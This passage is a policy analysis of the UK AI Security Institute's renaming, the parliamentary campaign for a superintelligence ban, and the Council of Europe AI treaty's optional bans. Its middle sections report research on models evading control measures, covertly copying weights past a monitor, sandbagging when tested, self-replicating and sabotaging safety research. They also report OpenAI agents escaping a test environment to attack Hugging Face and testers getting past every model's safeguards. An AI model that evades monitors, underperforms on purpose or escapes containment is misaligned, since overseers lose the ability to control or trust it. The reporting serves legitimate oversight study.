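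In the accompanying press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and Kyle said that its work "won't change". Those statements are hard to reconcile, because at the launch in 2023 the Sunak government had said the institute would explore all the risks, including "social harms like bias and misinformation" (UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*).

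The table compares the 2023 testing priorities with the February 2025 announcements and the research agenda the institute published after it was renamed.

| Subject | Founding priorities, 2023 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Outside the institute's focus |
| Freedom of speech | Not listed | Outside the institute's focus |
| Privacy, democracy and trust in institutions | Included | No research area of their own |
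| Manipulation and persuasion | Included | Included, as "human influence" |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included, with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory |
| Cyberattacks | Included | Included, with the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Other crime | Weapons acquisition only | New team with the Home Office, covering fraud and child sexual abuse images |
| Loss of control | Included | Included, as "autonomous systems" |
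| Strength of safeguards | Included | Included |
| Effects on jobs, markets and infrastructure | Not listed | New, as "societal resilience" |

The clearest loss is the work on bias. Freedom of speech had never been one of the institute's testing priorities, so excluding it removed nothing. Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, that his department was already dealing with bias elsewhere, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI. But he did not say that anyone running that scheme would see frontier models before their release, as the institute's testers do.

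The crime team was new, but the institute's links with the security services were not, since the 2023 plans already relied on secret information that only governments hold. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security "from the start", which is partly right. On its first anniversary, before the renaming, the AI Safety Institute was already describing its work in terms of cyberattacks, models that resist human control, and the manipulation of populations. The government had made bias a priority on paper in 2023, but the institute seems to have moved away from it before Kyle changed the name.

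### Did the institute abandon safety?

Some journalists thought the new name meant a narrower role for the institute. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* predicted that the institute would replace its work on bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" with cybersecurity and crime. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* described safety as broader than security because it also covers misinformation and AI's effects on society.

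The record contradicts them on loss of control. *Our Research Agenda* sets out plans to study whether models can evade the measures meant to control them, and whether they are inclined to try. One test checks whether a model doing a legitimate job can also copy a model's parameters out of a system without another AI system noticing. The institute also wants to detect models that deliberately underperform in tests. A model might misbehave too rarely for a small number of tests to reveal it, wait to misbehave until a date when testing has probably finished, or underperform whenever it recognises a test.

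The institute has kept publishing on these subjects. *RepliBench*, its study of self-replication, came out two months after the renaming. In April 2026 the institute published an evaluation of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and a paper on how the phrasing of a question affects a chatbot's tendency to flatter its user. The flattery paper has little to do with national security in the usual sense, and neither does an earlier survey of more than a thousand people, most of whom agreed that AI should disclose that it is not human. The Global Call's organisers want to ban AI systems from passing themselves off as people, so the institute has been collecting evidence on at least one use they would forbid.

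Since the change of name, the institute has continued to work on keeping AI under human control but has largely dropped the question of whether AI treats people fairly. Its publications show which subjects it covers but not how much staff time each receives, and the institute says it cannot publish the full scope of its research.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). After Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, he moved the AI Security Institute from the technology department to the Cabinet Office, which also houses his new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*.

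### The critics and the government's answers

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that is often critical of the technology industry, objected to the new defence links. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argued that frontier models themselves endanger national security, because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and extract sensitive training data. Khlaaf (2025) feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would clear such models for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be "insulated from industry partnerships".

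Kyle's speech partly answered the charge that the institute's testing was superficial. He reported that the institute had got around the safeguards of every model it had tested. The founding paper had also ruled out declaring any system safe. Ministers had a weaker answer on independence. They announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day as the new name, and the institute still depends on such companies for access to their models. The press release promised that the partnership would keep a "continued focus" on responsible development, but did not explain how testers would be kept separate from officials seeking the company's help with public services.

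Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes a shift from building reliable and ethical AI to fighting crime and security threats. Commenters on the institute's LinkedIn page similarly argued that safety also includes transparency, bias and responsible use. Kyle told MPs that the new name better reflected the priorities the team "have always focussed on" (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). His answer is more convincing on loss of control, which the institute still studies, than on bias, which the government had included in the institute's remit.

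### What a security approach means for red lines

Security officials and lawmakers who focus on rights can reach different rules on the same technology. The officials consider how an attacker, or an AI system that has escaped control, could harm the country and how to prevent it, while the lawmakers consider what no one, including the government, should be allowed to do to people.

A security assessment of live facial recognition, for example, would check whether criminals could fool the cameras or steal the watchlist. If the system passed, the assessors would have no reason to ask whether police should be scanning crowds at all. The EU starts with that question and limits police use in Article 5. The UK's institute now works with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing in England and Wales, and is unlikely to propose limits on police use. It would also have little reason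 to examine social scoring, because social scoring doesn't help attackers.

This difference predates the renaming. The Conservatives had decided in 2023 to rely on existing laws rather than introduce new prohibitions. But a government that tests only for security threats will collect little evidence that could support a ban on anything else.

For dangerous capabilities, a security approach may be a better starting point than a rights approach. The EU starts from rights, and it bans ten uses of AI but no capabilities. The British institute measures self-replication, deception and help with weapons, the abilities that campaigners most want to forbid. Concern about crime has also led the UK towards an outright ban. In February 2025 ministers announced plans to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for making images of child sexual abuse. Such tools have no safe version, so the plan comes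 close to a red line in the strict sense.

Ministers did not apply the same reasoning to frontier models. In Munich, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs", which sounds like a red line. But moments later he promised that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access", which left developers free to release models that might make that loss of control more likely.

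Secrecy is another difficulty. In 2023 the government promised that the institute would "make its work available to the world". By 2025 Kyle was saying that he could not publicly discuss the results of its tests on models from around the world but would share them with allies. The institute still publishes much of its work on hacking and self-replication, but its research agenda lists the misuse of AI in science as a priority without giving details of that work. This caution is understandable, but governments negotiating a ban on AI help with biological weapons would have to agree where the limit lies, and those that are not allies would have to take British evidence on trust.

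Sunak had invited China to Bletchley, whereas Kyle spoke of "the democratic world rallying together to maintain our leadership in AI". *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argued that the UK could lead on guardrails against loss of control but would need the support of both the United States and China.

### The plan to work with other middle powers

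In April 2026 the institute confirmed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find previously unknown weaknesses in software. Other governments took notice, and Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as Technology Secretary, wanted to use their interest. In a speech on 28 April at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, she said the UK would work more closely with other "middle powers", meaning influential countries other than the United States and China. These included France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

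Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, argued that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power and that the UK could gain influence only by becoming an "indispensable partner". She proposed joint investment in parts of the AI industry where allies shared an advantage, and cooperation on AI security. The international network would publish guidance in July on evaluating models. She said none of this would weaken the UK's relationship with the United States.

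She also rejected calls to "Pause AI" as a "double betrayal" of British talent and interests. She argued that if the UK withdrew, other countries would exploit the technology to its disadvantage. This is a reasonable objection to a moratorium that the UK adopts alone, but it has less force against an international ban on a few dangerous capabilities, which would bind the UK's competitors too.

The plan produced agreements on testing. On 25 May the British and Australian institutes agreed to share information on frontier models, work on good testing practice and possibly exchange staff (DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*). In July the network met in Seoul and issued the promised guidance on automated evaluations, which score a model's answers without direct human judgement, often with another model as the marker. The guidance is meant to help outside evaluators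 test models for governments and businesses, according to the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

In October the UK renewed its partnership with Canada. The two governments will work towards compatible security standards and share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They will also explore testing models together, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Neither the Australian nor the Canadian agreement, as announced, limits what a model may do.

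The UK's value to these partners depends on its access to American models, which is voluntary and could be lost. In September 2026 the institute disclosed that Anthropic was not giving anyone outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. According to press reports that month, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. On 12 October the AI Minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

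Narayan's other announcements that day were also about defence. The government would extend pilots that had found more than a thousand possible weaknesses in its computer systems and prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It would also consider a law requiring companies to report such incidents.

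Other middle powers had meanwhile gone further than the UK. In September, Australia and Canada, both partners of the British institute, joined the call led by Finland and Norway for the control of frontier models. The UK was "noticeably absent", according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), although Burnham had promised British leadership on a global agreement in his speech to the UN General Assembly that month.

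## Legislators who want bans on dangerous AI systems

By autumn 2026, neither the European Commission nor the British government had proposed banning a dangerous AI capability, though some legislators in both places wanted them to. Most of these legislators feared superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every field. Nobody has built it, but several leading companies say they aim to. In Britain, the campaign for a ban came mainly from ControlAI, a non-profit that warns superintelligence could cause human extinction. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, counted more than 125 MPs and peers among its supporters by late July.

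### The case for prohibition

Supporters of a ban argue that some failures would be permanent. Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, wrote in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that superintelligence is a threat on the scale of nuclear war, but that a bomb cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. He recalled that before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne argued that leading AI scientists offer no such reassurance and warn that no technical means of controlling a superintelligent system is in sight.

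Lord Strasburger told the House of Lords on 29 January 2026 that the aviation and nuclear industries would find even a 1% risk of catastrophe unthinkable (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Experts disagree about how near the danger is, and in the same debate Lord Tarassenko noted that the AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks superintelligence is a long way off. If LeCun is right, a ban on superintelligence alone would have few drawbacks, because it would stop nothing that anyone could do soon, but a ban that also restricted today's research would have more.

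The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is good evidence for this argument's claim that developers can lose track of their systems, but weak evidence for its claim that nobody could regain control of them. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment, reportedly a week before the company noticed, but Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion.

Supporters also argue that competition prevents companies from stopping on their own. Lord Hunt, who had called the January debate to ask for an international moratorium, said each company felt compelled to move faster because its rivals were doing the same. He cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said at Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries paused too. This is strong evidence for a treaty, since a developer that would accept a limit on everyone cannot safely adopt it alone. It gives less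 support to a purely British ban, which would leave the American and Chinese companies racing.

Third, the legislators object to voluntary promises. In June 2026 a peer told the Lords that the AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, before their launch. The peer said that some of the weaknesses could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, but that Anthropic released the models anyway. The minister did not dispute this account, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. Anthropic later withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, which strengthened the complaint.

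Governments have banned whole classes of weapon before. Hunt pointed to the nuclear disarmament treaty of the 1980s and to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which more than 98% of countries have ratified. Lord Clement-Jones preferred the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and claimed that every country had signed it within two years. The last UN members did not ratify it until 2009, though it took effect quickly.

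A better precedent may be the 14-day limit on experiments on human embryos, which a British committee under Mary Warnock recommended in the 1980s. Hunt said laboratories could then keep embryos alive for only two days, so the committee chose the limit before anyone could reach it. Britain's rule then helped set a standard abroad. But superintelligence has no measure as simple as an embryo's age in days.

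### The European signatories of the Global Call

The two members of the European Parliament who signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines are Brando Benifei, of the centre-left, and Sergey Lagodinsky, of the Greens. Benifei co-chairs the Parliament's working group on AI and was one of its two lead negotiators on the AI Act. Armangau reported that Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, and Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland, also signed.

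The signatories welcomed the EU's legislation but argued that a patchwork of national and European rules could not control a technology that crosses borders. They asked governments to start negotiating binding prohibitions quickly, and made no separate request of the Commission.

Armangau's report of the launch mentions no Commission reply. The closest thing to an official answer was the EU's statement at the United Nations three days later, which did not mention red lines. The European Parliament did not fully take up the demand, since its May 2026 resolution left the most serious risks undefined.

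Article 5 of the EU AI Act already bans some uses of AI, and Benifei and Lagodinsky want an agreement that goes further. British legislators have no equivalent law to build on and have concentrated on banning a kind of AI system rather than particular uses.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Bill

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short slot to argue for a new law. In his speech, Sobel said that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that nobody knew how to control it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

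ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system as one that can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

This definition does not mention intelligence, computing power or test performance. A system that outperformed every living biologist could remain legal if the authorities could still control it, while a less intelligent one might be illegal if it could disable police and army communications and do serious damage as a result. The rule is a capability ban because it covers what a system can do, even if the system has never done it. Regulators would face a separate difficulty in testing for these capabilities.

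The drafters did not want to wait until such a system existed, so they also included rules on three kinds of "precursor":

| Precursor | What it covers | Rule in ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI, and anything ministers add | Large suppliers must record who uses it and for what purpose |
| Skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation, obtaining money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons, all without meaningful human direction | Developers must take precautions against improving these skills |
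| Accelerants | AI systems that do AI research with substantial autonomy | Prohibited |

A British cloud company, for example, might have to keep a register of its customers and report any it suspected of working on superintelligence. A developer would have to filter its training data and avoid rewarding a model for hacking. A laboratory would commit a crime if it had an AI system choose its own experiments and improve other AI systems without a person approving the design and methods before each main stage.

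The bill's rules on skills would affect today's products more than its title suggests. Under the draft, deliberately improving one of the four skills also counts as helping to develop superintelligence. A security firm that trained a system to break into networks unaided could therefore face prosecution for the main offence, even if it only sold the system to companies testing their own defences. The four skills do not include self-replication, although ministers could add it.

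ControlAI's draft comes closer to a red line in the strict sense than anything in the EU's rules on frontier models. A company accused of deliberately developing superintelligence could not defend itself by showing that it had good intentions or had followed a voluntary safety code. An individual could be imprisoned for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, compared with 7% of turnover for breaking Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. The court would also have to order the destruction of the model and the equipment used to make it, unless investigators needed them as evidence.

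The draft would also give the state the powers that the AI Security Institute lacks. Inspectors could enter a company's premises, demand access to its models and test them without the company watching. The Home Secretary could order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months if one of its models was approaching a dangerous level of capability, even if the developer had broken no law.

A British ban could not apply to work done entirely abroad, so the draft would oblige the Home Secretary to seek, though not necessarily secure, a treaty prohibiting superintelligence worldwide. The treaty should include inspections and measures to induce other countries to join. The government would have to hold at least one ministerial meeting on the subject every six months and report to Parliament each year.

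Until a treaty existed, the ban would fall mainly on developers working in Britain, such as Google DeepMind. Lord Markham, a Conservative peer, had raised this objection in January, fearing that a one-sided moratorium would help North Korea or al-Qaeda to build superintelligence first, because superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear programme. The al-Qaeda example seems strained, since the companies now closest to building superintelligence spend billions on data centres that satellites can see, but the worry about rival states is harder to answer. Sobel conceded in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that his bill might not produce an international agreement by itself, but he said it would force the government to confront the threat.

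### The parliamentarians' letter and the second reading

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham asking him to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. They wanted the government to build "a coalition of the willing" (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The signatories included 15 former ministers, the former head of the civil service Robin Butler, Labour's John McDonnell, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and the former First Minister of Northern Ireland Arlene Foster.

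The signatories' range of parties is more impressive than their number, which is about one in twenty of Parliament's members and well below the 125 who supported ControlAI's wider campaign. Some of those supporters may not have seen the letter in time, but it is easier to agree that superintelligence threatens national security than to back a particular criminal law against it.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, published a report the same month. According to Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' articles, the report called for a single AI regulator and an AI bill to address the "scale and seriousness" of the threats to human rights. The committee based its case on people's rights, as the EU does, whereas Sobel and the letter's signatories based theirs on national security. Commenting on the report, Sobel said that no country, including the UK,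 had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose". Another Labour MP, Darren Jones, wrote an open letter urging the United Nations to intervene in the "unsafe development of super intelligence".

The Commons was due to hold the bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, on 13 November 2026. It is unclear whether MPs reached it that day. The bill was at a disadvantage because bills from MPs who have won a place in a ballot take priority for second reading, as Parallel Parliament explains. Other bills rarely progress without the government's help, and the government had already said that it would not support this one. According to Mondaq's earlier commentary, the bill was unlikely to go much further.

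### The proposal for an emergency off-switch

Sobel had earlier proposed a narrower measure with ControlAI's help and the support of more than ten MPs from several parties. His amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on protecting essential services, would have let the government order data centres in Britain to shut down as a last resort during an AI emergency. The definition of superintelligence in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* refers to systems that can compromise national security "autonomously", escape human oversight and upend international stability.

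Members of the House of Lords later proposed similar powers covering AI systems as well as data centres. Ministers could have used these powers when a system posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life. The Cabinet Office rejected the idea, telling BBC News that the UK could not "simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq (2026). The office added that blocking access in Britain would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing AI.

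That is a sound reason not to rely on an off-switch, but a weaker reason not to have one. The power was meant for a dangerous system running in a British data centre, where a shutdown order could work, and nobody had claimed that it would stop development abroad. If the system were running in Virginia and attacking a hospital in Leeds, the order would achieve little.

In June the United States had used its authority over Anthropic to restrict access to two AI models, Mythos and Fable. One peer told the Lords that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to make them unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen. Another said that Washington had acted under existing laws because of security flaws in the model. The British minister accepted that both models had become unavailable worldwide. Britain could not have given Anthropic that order, and the peers' amendment would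 have given the government control only over computers in Britain.

### How ministers answered

Parallel Parliament records that in March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, acknowledged that many experts took the possibility of losing control of advanced AI seriously, but ministers disagreed with the campaigners about what to do.

UK ministers most often answered that existing regulators should deal with AI where people use it. In the January debate, Baroness Lloyd said that regulators such as Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority were "best placed to understand the risks" in their own sectors. On 20 May an MP asked Narayan what he would do to introduce "enforceable, internationally agreed standards". According to Westminster Brief, Narayan pointed to rules "at the point of use", new powers over chatbots that produce illegal content, and the work of the AI Security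 Institute, none of which is an international standard.

Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, then asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. She said that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. Narayan replied that many of those cases were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law. Enforcement works for images because the police can prosecute the user who asked for them, but it does not work for a model that acts on its own. Clement-Jones made this point in January when he said that nobody could regulate "the use of something more intelligent than the regulator" sector by sector.

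On 16 June a peer asked the government to have the AI Security Institute develop red lines for AI systems in Britain, including those used by the state, and to put them in the promised AI bill. The minister said developers respected the institute, which was why it had early access to models, and that the government was helping regulators to take account of AI's risks. She did not say whether the institute would draw up red lines. When another peer asked for a legal power to delay or block the launch of a dangerous model, she again said sector regulators were best placed to judge the risks.

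Lloyd gave two further reasons in January. She said that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or 20 years, so the government needed evidence before it acted. The institute had tested more than 30 models by working closely with developers, she said, and "we think this is the best way to proceed". She also argued that Britain's security depended on "our being competitive in an AI-enabled world", because it mattered who built the models. Legislators could accept both points and still support a power to block a launch, since the institute's tests already supply evidence and ministers could use the power sparingly. Competitiveness is a stronger objection to Sobel's bill, which would prohibit some research in Britain while it continued elsewhere.

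Several peers who shared the campaigners' fears doubted that a moratorium could work. Tarassenko thought it unenforceable and asked instead for a consultation on whether the law should compel companies to let the institute test their models. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, called a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while Trump was President. She wanted companies to be required to report what they were doing with AI. Either measure could have given Britain more control without US agreement, but Lloyd promised neither in reply.

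In September the government said that Sobel's ban was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). A month later Narayan said that ministers would consider making companies report serious AI incidents, so the government would learn of a loss of control after it had happened.

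## The optional bans in the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe convention is a binding treaty that mentions bans on AI, and both the EU and the UK have signed it. It lets each signatory decide whether to ban anything, so the EU could sign with a list of bans in its own law and the UK could sign without one.

### The Council of Europe and its AI treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg. Its 46 member states include all 27 EU countries, Turkey, Ukraine and the UK, which remained a member after leaving the EU. The Council is separate from the EU and cannot pass laws. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which a court in Strasbourg enforces.

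In December 2021 a Council of Europe committee set out what a legal framework for AI might contain, and the member governments then told a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence to write a treaty. The EU joined the talks, along with 11 non-member states: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024, and the first governments signed it in Vilnius on 5 September.

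The final text of the convention requires its parties (the states that have ratified it, and the EU if it does) to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). They must protect privacy, prevent discrimination, assess risks, and give people a way to complain when an AI system violates their rights. The treaty is a "framework" convention because it sets general duties that later agreements can make more specific.

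States outside Europe can join the treaty, as the Vietnamese broadcaster VOVWorld noted when ministers adopted it, but only those that took part in the talks can sign it now. Any other state needs an invitation, which the Council can issue only after the treaty has taken effect and every party has agreed. South Korea, Brazil and Kazakhstan, whose AI laws or bills resemble the EU's to different degrees, therefore cannot join yet.

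### What the clause on bans requires

Article 16(4) is the only sentence in the convention that deals with bans. It requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for certain uses of AI "where it considers such uses incompatible with" human rights, the functioning of democracy or the rule of law.

The explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) confirms that each party decides for itself which uses of AI are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and whether to respond with a moratorium, a ban or a milder measure. The decision does not need the approval of a court or committee.

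The AI treaty names no use that always fails the standard, although the standard sounds firm because the Council's members already have duties under the European Convention on Human Rights. The explanatory report reserves bans for an "unacceptable risk" and suggests that governments first look for ways to reduce the risk. The EU uses the same phrase for the practices in Article 5 of the AI Act, but its legislators had already decided that no safeguard would be enough for those practices.

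The duty to act is weak. A government must consider a ban on reading workers' emotions from their faces only if it objects to the practice, and even then it may choose guidance for employers instead. It must still take some action, because the preceding paragraph of Article 16 requires measures that seek to ensure that harmful effects are "adequately addressed".

The article has no rule on reviewing a ban. The explanatory report recommends that governments consult the public and set up a review procedure, so that they can lift a ban once the risk has fallen or good safeguards exist. That advice is not binding, and the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

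A government can therefore comply with Article 16(4) without setting any red lines. The clause also covers only uses of AI, so it does not address a model that copies itself without permission. The convention excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The test that led to the attack on Hugging Face might meet that exception, but the parties would then have to assess the risks, not impose a ban.

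### How the bans became optional

The treaty began with real prohibitions. On 30 June 2022 the chair of the committee, the Swiss official Thomas Schneider, proposed a first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022). The Council restricted its circulation, but Statewatch, a civil liberties group, published a copy. Article 14 listed practices that "shall be banned":

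- the use of AI by public authorities to identify people, sort them or infer their emotions from biometric data
- social scoring that determines access to essential services and leads to unfair treatment
- any other use by public authorities that has no legitimate aim and conflicts with the core values of democratic societies

A separate article covered dangers missing from the list. It would have required every party to have a legal power to ban or suspend AI systems that posed an unacceptable risk, measured by a common method in an appendix that the drafters had not yet written. A ban would have been a last resort, based on objective evidence and subject to independent review.

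Six months later, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023), dated 6 January 2023, dropped the list, the common method and the independent review. It required only that each country provide for "the possibility of imposing a moratorium or ban" where a national authority thought one appropriate and necessary. This was the largest single retreat, and it came before governments had finished a first reading of the text.

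The committee completed its first reading by July 2023, when it issued the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023) followed in December, after a second reading, and the committee settled the final wording in March 2024.

| Subject | June 2022 | January 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
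|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned practices | Yes | No | No |
| Other bans | Each party must have the power to ban unacceptable risks | Each party must have the power to ban certain applications | Each party must assess whether it needs a ban |
| Who judges the risk | Each party, using a common method | A national authority | Each party |
| Review of a ban | Independent review required | No rule | Advice in the explanatory report |
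| Private companies | Covered | Covered | Each party chooses how to address their risks |
| National defence | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| National security | No general exemption | No general exemption | Each party may exempt it |

The final clause is weaker than the January 2023 version because a government can now ratify the treaty without having any legal power to ban an AI use. It is slightly stronger in another way, since it refers to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, whereas the earlier text let the authority decide what was "appropriate and necessary" without giving a standard.

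Negotiators also softened a rule close to one of the Global Call's proposed red lines. Both early drafts would have given people a right to know they were dealing with an AI system and, where appropriate, to ask for a human being. The final text only requires governments to "seek to ensure" that people receive notice, as appropriate for the context.

Some of the dropped wording would have been hard to defend. Read literally, the ban on biometric identification by public authorities would have stopped police from using AI to match fingerprints from a crime scene. The rule on social scoring was much more precise, so the problem with the biometric rule does not explain why the whole list was dropped.

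### What the EU wanted

In August 2022, weeks after the convention's first draft, the European Commission asked the member governments for a mandate to negotiate, and the Council of the EU granted it in November. The treaty would overlap with much of the AI Act, which the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating, and the Commission wanted the two to be compatible.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, advised in October 2022 that the Council of Europe convention should itself prohibit AI systems that pose unacceptable risks, including those used for social scoring. Its staff later joined the Commission's delegation to the talks, alongside the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency.

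The first draft posed a problem for the Commission because its biometric ban went further than the proposed AI Act. EU governments wanted exceptions for their own police, and a treaty without those exceptions would have forced the EU to rewrite its bill or stay out. That was a reason to oppose a stricter list of bans in the treaty, but not every list, since the EU could have asked for one that matched Article 5 of the Act.

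The EU secured a convention compatible with its own law. The convention takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD, as the AI Act largely does. Under Article 27, EU member states apply EU rules in their dealings with each other, and Article 22 allows any party to protect people more strongly than the treaty requires. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) reproduces the Commission's proposal for joining the convention, under which the EU would implement it "exclusively" through its own laws. The EU could therefore ratify without changing Article 5 of the AI Act.

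### Private companies and national security

Governments did not publish their negotiating positions, so the best evidence of what the UK wanted comes from press reports at the time and ministers' later statements. In early 2024, the press reported that the United States was leading an effort to limit the treaty to public authorities and let each country decide whether to include companies. The UK, Canada and Israel reportedly supported this, while the Commission wanted companies covered from the start.

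The compromise came closer to the American position. Every party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must address the risks "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose" of the convention. Each government declares whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, those measures can be voluntary.

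Article 16(4), which requires governments to consider bans, is one of the obligations that a government can decline to apply to companies. The duty would then cover the state's own use of AI but not most commercial products. The convention allows no reservations except one for federal states, but this choice has a similar effect.

In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova, a law lecturer at Lund University in Sweden, attributes the way the treaty covers companies to the setting in which governments negotiated it. *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), published by CAIDP, an American research group on AI policy, defends the choice as necessary because legal systems differ. Those differences explain why countries need different methods, but they are a less convincing reason for different levels of protection,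 since many human rights treaties set a common duty and let each state choose how to fulfil it.

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of members of national parliaments, objected before ministers adopted the treaty that the draft did not cover public and private bodies equally, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. The Assembly asked member states to apply the principles to companies in full when they ratified. Its resolution, published on its website, PACE, still "warmly welcomes the finalisation" of the text.

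Security was less divisive between Brussels and London. The convention does not cover national defence, because the Council's founding statute excludes it. A party does not have to apply the convention to national security, but its agencies must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. The convention covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. If police and an intelligence service shared a facial recognition system, the convention would therefore apply when officers used it to look for a burglar.

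Civil society groups had opposed blanket exemptions for defence and national security in a joint statement, *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. They lost on defence, and on national security they won only the reminder about human rights law. The British and American governments wanted room for their intelligence services, and the EU had no strong reason to resist, since its AI Act also excludes military, defence and national security uses.

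### A private social score in Spain and in the UK

Suppose a company sells landlords a score for would-be tenants. It calculates the score from their social media posts, their friends' debts and how often they have complained to shops, and landlords turn away people with low scores.

Social scoring by companies is already illegal in Spain under Article 5 of the AI Act. The convention adds no further ban, and it would not stop the EU from repealing the existing one, because a government that changed its mind about social scoring would no longer "consider" it incompatible with human rights.

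No UK law bans the score itself. A rejected tenant could complain to the data protection regulator or go to court, arguing that the firm had used personal data unfairly or that the score put members of an ethnic group at a disadvantage. The product might be legal if the firm held its data lawfully and its scores did not discriminate.

British ratification would not necessarily change that. If the government applied the treaty's obligations to companies, it would have to consider whether private social scoring was incompatible with human rights and, if so, whether to ban it, but it might decide that existing laws were enough. Tenants would gain more from the article on remedies, which would entitle them to enough information to contest a decision that relied substantially on the score. If the government chose "other appropriate measures" instead, it could address the risk with guidance for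 landlords and never consider a ban.

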